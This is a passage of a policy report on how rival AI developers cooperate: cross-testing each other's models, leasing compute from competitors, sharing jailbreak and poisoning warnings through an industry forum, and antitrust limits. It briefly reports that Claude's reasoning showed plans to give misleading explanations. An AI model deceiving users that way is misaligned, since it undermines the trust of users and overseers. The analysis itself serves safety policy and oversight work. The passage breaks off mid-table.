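The same incentives could make both sides too lenient. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would raise barriers for smaller rivals without making models much safer. The 2025 reports offer some evidence against crude favouritism in either direction. Anthropic published results in which o3 looked better than Claude, and OpenAI corrected a grading error that had made its own models look better. But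 readers cannot tell whether either company left out a more embarrassing result.

The two developers also had unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read reasoning text from Claude Opus 4 and quoted it to show how the model planned misleading explanations. Anthropic could not run any test that required access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

The five trust questions have the following answers for this exercise:

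1. Who can see the model? Each tester saw the rival's answers, including some that filters would normally have blocked. OpenAI also saw some of Claude's reasoning. Neither company needed to hand over weights or unreleased models.
2. Who can see the test? The tested model's developer could. Anthropic was also releasing several of its tests, so it had less to lose from a leak.
3. Who can falsify the result? Either company could have done so, as developer or as tester. Outsiders could repeat some of Anthropic's tests on the public models, though without the relaxed filters.
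4. Who can cut off access? Each developer could close the other's account at any time.
5. Who decides what is published? Each tester wrote and published its own report. Neither company mentions a power to veto the other's, but a company that hoped for another round had reason to listen to its rival's objections.

### Testing as cover for competition

A developer testing a rival's model can use the outputs to train its own, a practice called distillation. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. A cross-testing agreement could give that approval for testing only.

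The number of outputs is a rough guide to the risk of distillation. In Anthropic's largest test, the tested model produced half the turns in each conversation. If the conversation counts apply to each model, Anthropic collected about 1,000 × 16 + 250 × 40 = 26,000 replies per model, or 104,000 from OpenAI's four models. That is less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges three Chinese developers drew from Claude. A cap on prompts could therefore allow a serious test while hindering large-scale distillation. Other safeguards would still matter if the tester could read the model's full reasoning.

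A cap would do little to stop a competitor from using test results to plan its own product. If a developer learns that a rival's model writes better code, it knows where to improve, even if it never trains on that model's outputs. Safety researchers and product teams can send identical prompts, so the model's owner cannot easily tell them apart.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute of this kind after they ran the tests but before they published the results. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites *Wired*'s report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff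 had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms. Hannah Wong of OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was industry standard. She called the decision disappointing and noted that OpenAI had not revoked Anthropic's access.

Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse takes this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Either way, the exception doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI described what it had been doing as benchmarking.

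A customer can also lose access because its owner changes or might change. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company, a purchase that never happened. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would cut off another coding company, Cursor, after SpaceX bought it, but reversed the decision in December under a new agreement with stronger limits on how its models' outputs could be used, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

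Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, still wanted their companies to keep testing each other's models, including future ones, and to bring in other developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Zaremba said the revocation had nothing to do with the joint tests. He argued that the industry had to find a way to set safety standards even while companies competed over users, staff and products. Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped that joint tests would become more regular.

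Bowman and colleagues were more reserved in their report. They expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use could reach more developers with less effort. That seems right for tests that don't need to stay secret. However, a developer running a published test on a rival's model cannot switch off the rival's filters, and each developer still decides which results to report about its own models.

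### Attempts to repeat the exercise

No pair of developers appears to have published a second round of cross-tests by early December 2026. The Information reported that September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, that the two companies had come close to arranging one. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the proposed legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the data from its tests.

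Accounts differ on what happened next. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both describe ongoing negotiations. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, writes that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This account is third-hand, but it fits The Information's word "neared" and its suggestion that the talks came before that summer's security incidents.

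The proposed terms would have fixed only some of the problems of 2025. A ban on keeping data would have made distillation a clear breach of contract, but compliance would have been as hard to verify as zero data retention. A tester that deleted its data could also have lacked the transcripts it needed to defend a disputed finding. Because the deal covered only commercial models, neither company could have tested the other's next model before release.

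Legal risk may make earlier testing less attractive. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that a developer's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival's warning. Ehsan argues that the first developer to accept such testing takes on this risk while its competitors avoid it, so voluntary schemes are unlikely to last. The argument is plausible, but a developer could also benefit from testing, because it could later use a clean result to show that it had taken care. The same risk arises with any outside tester whose warnings leave a written record. OpenAI accepted that risk in November 2026, when it agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its internal systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

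## Compute from a rival, a reseller or a shared pool

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most large AI models). Elon Musk's company xAI had built it to train Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic rented it from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI in February. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Musk publicly attacked Claude in those words, also in February.

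Both companies had reason to make a deal. Anthropic had been short of compute since late 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* points out that SpaceX had spare chips because Grok had far fewer users than its main rivals. SpaceX's AI business had also lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool after the deal.

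### The price and the exit clause

SpaceX disclosed the price in its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. In return it got about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and at Colossus II, a newer site where SpaceX was also training Grok 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total value.

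After the first three months, however, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would then be committed to only about three months' rent at any time. That rent comes to 3 × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion, or 8% of the headline figure.

SpaceX's original clause of 20 May, quoted in Willison (2026), let either party leave on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. Musk then wrote on X that the deal was a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice "thereafter". SpaceX added the three-month minimum to its prospectus the following Monday, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Musk probably meant the three months plus the 90 days' notice, which total about 180 days. Taken literally, his description would mean a deal of at least nine months that committed Anthropic to as much as $11.25 billion, instead of $7.5 billion.

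The two companies later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those Anthropic disclosed in October, before its own share sale.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Headline total | nearly $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
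| Three months' payments | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Three months' payments as a share of the total | 8% | 8% |

Anthropic named only the months when the minimum periods end. If they end on the first of the month, the agreements could expire by early April and the end of May 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) counts from the last day of each month and gets late April and late June. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was therefore committed to at most seven more months of payments, or about $21.7 billion.

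### Who gains from a short lease

A short lease favours whichever party can replace the other more quickly. In May, staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its contracts with Anthropic, which a company must do if its business depends substantially on them. SpaceX answered that other customers would readily take the chips, or it could use them for its own models. By the third quarter, though, a single unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic.

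Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, suggested in November that SpaceX could threaten to leave and then demand two or three times the price. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports Musk's reply that the clause "works both ways", because SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became cheap. Palihapitiya is right about a market where compute is scarce, and Musk about one where it is plentiful. Anthropic would pay no more than the capacity is worth to it, and no more than equivalent capacity would cost elsewhere. In a shortage, the second limit rises or disappears because equivalent capacity is hard or impossible to rent. Doubling the October price would cost Anthropic another $3.1 billion a month.

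Ninety days is also short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre. Musk has claimed that SpaceX needs eight or nine months and its competitors two and a half years. If those figures are right, a tenant that started building on the day it received notice would be without the capacity for five or six months at SpaceX's pace, or 27 months at its competitors' pace.

Anthropic has other capacity on order, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before it arrives. At the full rate, SpaceX's capacity costs $37.2 billion a year, while Anthropic expected to spend about $45.8 billion with its longer-term suppliers in the year to September 2027. Short-term compute costs more per chip, so spending overstates SpaceX's share of the computing. Losing that capacity would still be serious for a company that already turns away demand.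 An unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested in November that the deal would end by mid-2027, but Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

Musk has also said that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. SpaceX lists no such condition in its summary of the terms. The full contracts might contain one, but SpaceX argued that it did not have to file them. Once the minimum periods end, the condition hardly matters, because SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice for any reason. It would matter if it let SpaceX act sooner. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as harm, and SpaceX would be a poor judge because it sells a competing model.

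SpaceX rents compute to other AI companies on similar terms. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developer Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Google negotiated more protection against late delivery than SpaceX has described for Anthropic. If SpaceX fails to supply 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, Google can end the deal after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee.

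Google pays about $8,400 per GPU per month, while Anthropic pays about $3,800 under the June terms. The chips may differ, so this does not show that Anthropic got a bargain. But each new tenant can look up what earlier ones paid, which makes it harder for SpaceX to bluff about its costs. Some worthwhile trades fail because one side has private information of this kind.

### What a host can learn from the machines

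A host can learn a lot about a model without opening a single file. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 rented chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training software rarely keeps chips fully busy, so assume 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The host can estimate the total compute used from the chip count and dates in its billing records and the utilisation, which it can estimate from power use. Training also looks different from serving customers. During training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data with each other at regular intervals. A model that serves customers exchanges more data with the outside world, and its load rises and falls with the working day.

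The host can estimate the model's size from network traffic. In one common form of training, *N* groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different data and then average their updates. With a method called ring all-reduce, each group sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the update at every step, which is nearly twice its size when *N* is large. If *N* is large and the host's switches count 4 terabytes leaving each group per step, the update is about 2 terabytes. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model has about a trillion parameters. Developers often compress or divide their updates, so this estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

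The compute provider can also estimate a model's size from its stored files. A typical checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per parameter: a 2-byte copy, a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore about 14 terabytes. Encryption hides the files' contents but not their size or how often the developer saves them.

Serving customers exposes commercial information instead. The host can see demand grow after a launch and fall when a rival releases something better. SpaceX sells Grok to many of the same customers, so Claude's hourly load would be useful to it even if it never saw a prompt.

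To read a tenant's prompts or weights, the host has to access the server's memory. In an ordinary cloud service, each customer uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the host's software manages. An administrator of that software can usually copy the virtual machine's memory. In a "bare-metal" lease, the tenant installs its own operating system on the physical server, so the host can't copy memory this way. But the host still has physical access, and most servers contain a small management computer that can restart the machine or replace its low-level software. Tenants can ask to control the management computer too, but they then have to trust the host's technicians not to tamper with it.

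Tenants have several other protections. They can encrypt stored files with keys that the host never holds, and encrypt data as it crosses the network. Secure enclaves extend encryption to data in use. A tenant can also check for tampering with its model by sending prompts whose correct outputs it already knows. If the host alters a share *f* of requests at random, *n* test prompts will catch at least one alteration with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 1%, 300 prompts give a 95% chance of catching one. Small numerical differences between chips can change a model's wording, so the tenant should compare the model's scores for each possible next word instead of the final text. The method fails if the host can recognise the test prompts and leave them unaltered.

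The tenant can also limit what it puts on the provider's site. Anthropic said it would use Colossus to serve its subscribers. That puts Claude's weights and users' prompts on SpaceX's site, but it exposes less than training a new model there would, because Anthropic can keep its training data and methods elsewhere.

Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and data. This would help Anthropic in court if SpaceX copied them, but Anthropic would first have to discover the copying. SpaceX made a different deal with Cursor, the coding company it later bought. Cursor received compute, and SpaceX expected access to records of how programmers used Cursor's product, which it planned to use to improve Grok. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor at a valuation of $60 billion. A developer that cannot afford to rent compute might accept such terms, but it gives up the information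 that other tenants try hardest to protect.

### Cloud companies that compete with their tenants

Anthropic's older compute suppliers are also its rivals. Google trains Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft build their own models. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to the three companies at $276.2 billion, with about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon agreement runs to April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

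These contracts carry the opposite risk from the SpaceX lease. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that the parties mostly cannot cancel them unless one commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic can therefore plan years ahead without worrying that Google will take its chips back for Gemini. But if demand for Claude fell by half, Anthropic would still owe the full amount. Under the SpaceX lease, it could stop paying in about three months once the minimum periods had passed.

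The large clouds also have more to lose from mistreating a tenant. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, though thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that these carry no vote. Clouds also earn fees when they resell Claude to their own customers. A cloud company caught reading one tenant's model could lose thousands of other tenants, most of whom have nothing to do with AI development. SpaceX has named only a few large tenants, so it has less outside business at stake. Spying is still possible, and an investor has an additional reason to want inside information. A cloud that sells both its own model and Claude can also decide which to promote.

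Using several hosts reduces the damage if one withdraws. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work over Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. A developer with four equal hosts loses only a quarter of its capacity if one withdraws. But the model can leak from any host that runs it. If each host has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak across four hosts is 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). A developer could give each host a different model, but then it could not shift work freely between them and would lose some of the protection against a sudden withdrawal.

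Anthropic is also trying to depend less on competitors. It has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out computing capacity. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and building while Anthropic leases the chips itself. The partners don't need to manage the software on the servers. They can still cut the power, and their staff can reach the hardware, but they have no models of their own that would benefit.

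Even Google, which has its own chips and data centres, rents compute from SpaceX. Both companies supply Anthropic, and all three sell competing models. This mutual dependence could restrain each of them, since a supplier that behaves badly may later need capacity from a former customer. It also means a dispute between two of them could disrupt the third.

### Resale chains

A reseller rents capacity from one company and sells it to another. In June 2025, Reuters reported that CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, would supply Nvidia chips to Google Cloud, which would sell the capacity to OpenAI. CoreWeave already sold capacity directly to OpenAI, so the two did not need Google to introduce them. The deal let Google serve a large customer without waiting for new data centres, and it gave CoreWeave a wealthy buyer when it depended heavily on Microsoft.

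In a chain like this, the reseller allocates capacity through private contracts, usually to whoever commits to buying the most for the longest time. It learns what its supplier charges, what its customer will pay and how much the customer plans to grow. A reseller that also trains models can use all of this information, though it doesn't necessarily see the customer's model. In this case, CoreWeave would run the machines, and how much Google could see would depend on whether the work passed through Google's software.

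The final customer has to trust both the reseller and its supplier. If each has an independent 95% chance of honouring its contract for the year, the chance that both do is about 90%. Mismatched notice periods add to the risk. Suppose the supplier gives 90 days' notice to a reseller that has promised its customer 180. The reseller must then find 90 days of replacement capacity, probably in a hurry, or break its promise. A careful customer would ask for the right to take over the reseller's contract with the supplier if the reseller fails.

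A chain can also hide the parties from each other. The company that runs the machines may know only the reseller's name. This protects the customer's plans, but it also makes the company less able to notice that a dangerous or sanctioned customer is using its chips.

### Marketplaces and price contracts

GPU marketplaces let many owners rent to many users. On Vast.ai, owners list their machines and prices, and users choose among them. Users who want a lower price can bid for "interruptible" time, and the machine pauses their work if someone bids more. SF Compute is closer to a commodity exchange, where users buy blocks of time on a cluster and can sell back what they don't need. Both marketplaces allocate capacity mainly by price, rather than by intended use.

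The operator of a marketplace learns who is bidding, how much compute they want and when. This information is valuable when a developer is about to start a large run, so the operator should not trade on its own account. The user also has to trust the machine's owner, who may be a stranger. The owner has the same power over memory and software as any other host, and may have misdescribed the hardware. The marketplace can test machines and publish ratings, which discourages cheating by owners who want to keep renting there. A marketplace is a reasonable place to run a public test on an open model, but a bad place for secret weights or a private test set.

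Other contracts cover only the price of compute and don't supply the compute itself. A start-up called Ornn, for example, has built a market around an index of GPU rental prices. Generally, the buyer receives money if the index rises above an agreed price and pays if it falls below. Suppose a developer will need 10,000 GPUs for three months, or 21.9 million GPU-hours, and buys contracts for that amount at $2.50 an hour. If the price rises to $4, the rental costs $87.6 million, but the contracts pay the developer 21.9 million × $1.50 = $32.85 million. The net cost is $54.75 million, the same as renting at $2.50.

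The contract pays out in cash, not chips, so a developer whose provider takes back capacity during a shortage may still find nothing to rent. The hedge also works only if the developer's own rent moves with the index. A company that rents out hundreds of thousands of GPUs could bet that the index will rise, then withhold some of them to push it up. The exchange would need to watch for this, as regulators do in markets for oil and grain.

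### Public pools and research grants

Governments allocate compute mainly by reviewing applications. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with other agencies and with companies that donated computing time and access to models. Researchers propose a project, and reviewers judge its merit and whether the requested resources suit it.

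The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU runs with participating countries, offers companies several ways to use its AI supercomputers. It grants requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to eligible applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. Larger requests get more scrutiny, and expert reviewers assess those above 50,000 GPU-hours. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The UK government promised priority access to the resource to its AI Security Institute, which does safety testing.

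These pools are tiny compared with a commercial lease. The June terms cover 325,000 GPUs at Colossus, which provide 50,000 GPU-hours in about nine minutes. Isambard-AI has fewer than 2% as many chips. A public pool could not have solved Anthropic's shortage, but it can help evaluators. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would run an eight-GPU server for 52 days, which is enough for many tests on models whose weights are public. Evaluators with free compute still need the developer's permission to test a closed model.

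Some funders reserve compute for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has run a free cluster for researchers in the field. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK institute, combines grants with cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Donated credits help researchers start quickly but tie them to the donor's cloud. A team planning to publish criticism of Amazon's or Anthropic's models might prefer a different sponsor.

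A shared pool's operators and reviewers learn things about a project that a commercial provider might not, because applicants have to describe their methods, aims and often their preliminary results. The best reviewers available may also be working on the same problem. An evaluator can describe the general design of a private test without including the questions, but a vague proposal is less likely to win an allocation. Allocating compute first come, first served avoids most of this disclosure, but it favors early applicants over stronger projects.

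### Trust questions for compute

For compute, the question changes from who can see the test to who can see the workload, which may include a test.

| | Lease from a rival | Resale chain | Marketplace | Public pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the model? | The host, if it can read memory | The operator, and the reseller if its software handles the work | The machine's owner | The pool's operators |
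| Who can see the workload? | The host sees load and traffic, and prompts if it can read memory | The operator sees the load; the reseller sees orders and bills | The owner sees the load; the marketplace sees bids | Operators see the load; reviewers see the research plan |
| Who can falsify the result? | The host, by changing the software or settings | Either company, if it controls the software | The owner, who can also misdescribe the hardware | The operators, though they have less to gain |
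| Who can cut off access? | The host, on notice or in breach of contract | The operator or the reseller | The owner, or a higher bidder for interruptible time | The public body, or whoever sets its budget |
| Who decides what is published? | The two parties, except where securities law requires disclosure | The companies in the chain, with the same exception | The marketplace, which usually publishes prices but not customers' names | The funder, which may require a public report |

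### Compute providers as regulators' intermediaries

What a host learns about its customers makes it a risky business partner but could also make it useful to a government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the systems they host, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

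Heim and colleagues argued that verification doesn't require reading a customer's data. Providers already hold enough ordinary technical and billing information to estimate whether a job is training or serving a model and how much computing it has used. In the earlier example, a provider could report a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations without knowing what the model was learning. The regulator could then ask the developer for its safety tests.

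The United States had begun to build such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

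California's legislature passed a stronger version in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required the operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, places its safety duties on developers. The EU's AI Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes pose systemic risk.

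Part of the idea survives in export controls. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer in China or certain other countries would use advanced chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning gives providers a reason to ask who their customers are, but it covers far fewer cases than Heim and colleagues had in mind and does not address whether an American developer has tested its model properly.

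Deals like the Colossus lease strengthen one objection to the proposal. If SpaceX had a legal duty to verify Anthropic's activities, it would have an official reason to collect information about a competitor. If it could also enforce the rules, it would have another way to cut Anthropic off. The law could limit providers to reporting a few agreed figures and leave every decision to the regulator. It could also bar the staff who prepare the reports from sharing them with the provider's own AI teams. Both groups would still work for the same company, so the regulator would have to audit the separation.

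Developers could also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several hosts. If four hosts shared a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations equally, each would have less than 0.8 × 10²⁶ to report, which is below the old American limit. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, which discourages splitting, but Anthropic already has the software to manage several providers. A regulator could detect a split run by adding the hosts' reports together, provided every reseller passed on the final customer's name. Developers that own their chips would have no outside provider to report them, so the regulator would need to require the same figures from them directly.

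## Coordination through an industry body, and the limits of competition law

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which rival AI developers coordinate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later, bringing it to six members. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

### What the members share

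In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as follows:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in training data.
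- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share the identity of suspected attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Sharing is voluntary. If Google finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, it can pass the details to the Forum, which alerts researchers at the other members. Each company then tests its own model and decides what to change. The Forum had already tried this when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. The Forum's announcements give no deadline for reporting a flaw and no rule for deciding which members to tell.

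A member of an industry body that withholds its own discoveries still receives everyone else's. The other members cannot easily tell whether it withheld something or found nothing, so the threat of retaliation enforces sharing less well than in a swap between two companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and that it planned a trial with frontier developers outside its membership. The Forum believes the exchange has made members' models safer, but it gives no count of items shared and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result.

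The agreement doesn't oblige members to share compute, private test sets or access to their models, such as a checkpoint or an API without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic needed a separate deal to test each other's models in 2025. Under the agreement, a member learns of a rival's dangerous capability only if the rival reports it. According to NIST's slides on the Forum's work, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum also doesn't handle mandatory incident reports, which developers send to a government after something has gone wrong.

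### Detecting distillation together

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the companies were sharing information about attempts that broke their terms of service. Useful clues would include payment details, network addresses and prompt patterns common to several fraudulent accounts.

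Sharing warnings helps if the same group is copying several models. Suppose each of the three companies has an independent 40% chance of spotting the group in a given month. Working alone, each company misses it 60% of the time. If any company that spots the group warns the others, the group goes unnoticed only about 22% of the time (0.6³). The real gain is probably smaller, because accounts that get past one company's filters may well get past another's.

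A warning of this kind reveals something about a company's customers and how it detects copying, but nothing about a model's weights. Sharing warnings also makes mistakes more harmful. If OpenAI wrongly reports a legitimate start-up and all three companies close its accounts, the start-up loses access to three of the leading models at once. Each company should therefore check the evidence and make its own decision. Deciding separately is also legally safer, since an agreement to refuse a customer could count as a boycott.

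### Common test methods

Developers could also agree on how to test their models. Their published scores are often hard to compare, even on the same test. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to advertise new models. OpenAI reported scores on only 477 of the problems from its o3-mini model onwards. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. Anthropic averaged results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7, while Google used 10 for Gemini 3. The companies also gave their models different tools.

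If 23 of the 500 problems are left out, a model that solves 380 of the remaining 477 scores 79.7%. On the full set, it would score between 76.0%, if it failed all 23, and 80.6%, if it solved them all. Companies often advertise differences smaller than this 4.6-point range.

One remedy is for developers to agree on a common method for each public test and sign a joint report of the results, including those for older models. The method would have to specify the problems, the number of attempts, the tools and how much a model may reason before answering. Developers would probably disagree most about tools, because a model does worse with unfamiliar ones, as OpenAI's did in Anthropic's software. They could each publish one score with standard tools and another with their own. They would also need to mark scores from different versions of a test as not comparable, as Euro NCAP, the European car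 safety programme, does with its crash ratings. Each company would still run its own tests, so readers would have to trust it to follow the method and report bad results.

The other remedy is to have a third party run the tests. A developer would give it API access to a checkpoint at least a week before release, and the third party would commit to publishing the scores at launch. Developers could also give it their private tests. OpenAI could then learn how Claude does on OpenAI's unpublished questions without running them itself, and Anthropic could do the same with GPT. For this to work, the third party needs enough funders to survive losing one, and no developer should sit on its board. Even then, the checkpoint might differ from the released model, and the tested developer could still log the questions.

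The Forum has begun work on one common method. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that it published for comment until 21 December 2026. The draft rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales:

1. How much more a cyberattacker could do with the jailbroken model than with existing tools
2. How many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for
3. How easy it is to use
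4. How easy it is to discover

A jailbreak scores 0 on the first and most important scale if an attacker could do just as well with other tools, and 3 if the model becomes about as useful as one with no safeguards. A common scale would help members decide how urgently to respond to a warning, but the Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

Agreeing on how to measure danger is different from agreeing on what to do about it. Six developers can promise to run the same hacking test with ten attempts per question, and each can still release whatever it likes, but if they promise not to release any model that scores above 60%, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy.

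### What competitors may tell each other

Under competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, rivals are expected to decide independently what to sell, when and at what price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm analysis, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

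An agreement between competitors can break competition law even if it is meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. AI developers can therefore defend a joint project by showing that it leads to better products, but they would find it much harder to argue that the public is safer when they compete less.

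In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids restrictive agreements, "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) and decisions by associations of companies. The Forum could count as such an association. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials consider a concerted practice or an exchange of information enough to bring a case over pricing algorithms. Companies can justify a restriction if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

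The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, because they agreed not to do better than the law required. The fine was about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A common safety standard for AI should therefore set a minimum and leave each developer free to exceed it.

US authorities have been more encouraging about security warnings. In a 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the same reasoning applies to AI vulnerabilities, misuse, incident reports and defences, but not necessarily to discussions of capabilities, release dates or spending on training. The table below applies that distinction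 to what developers might want to share. The ratings are rough because courts look closely at the facts of each case.

| What a developer tells its rivals | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
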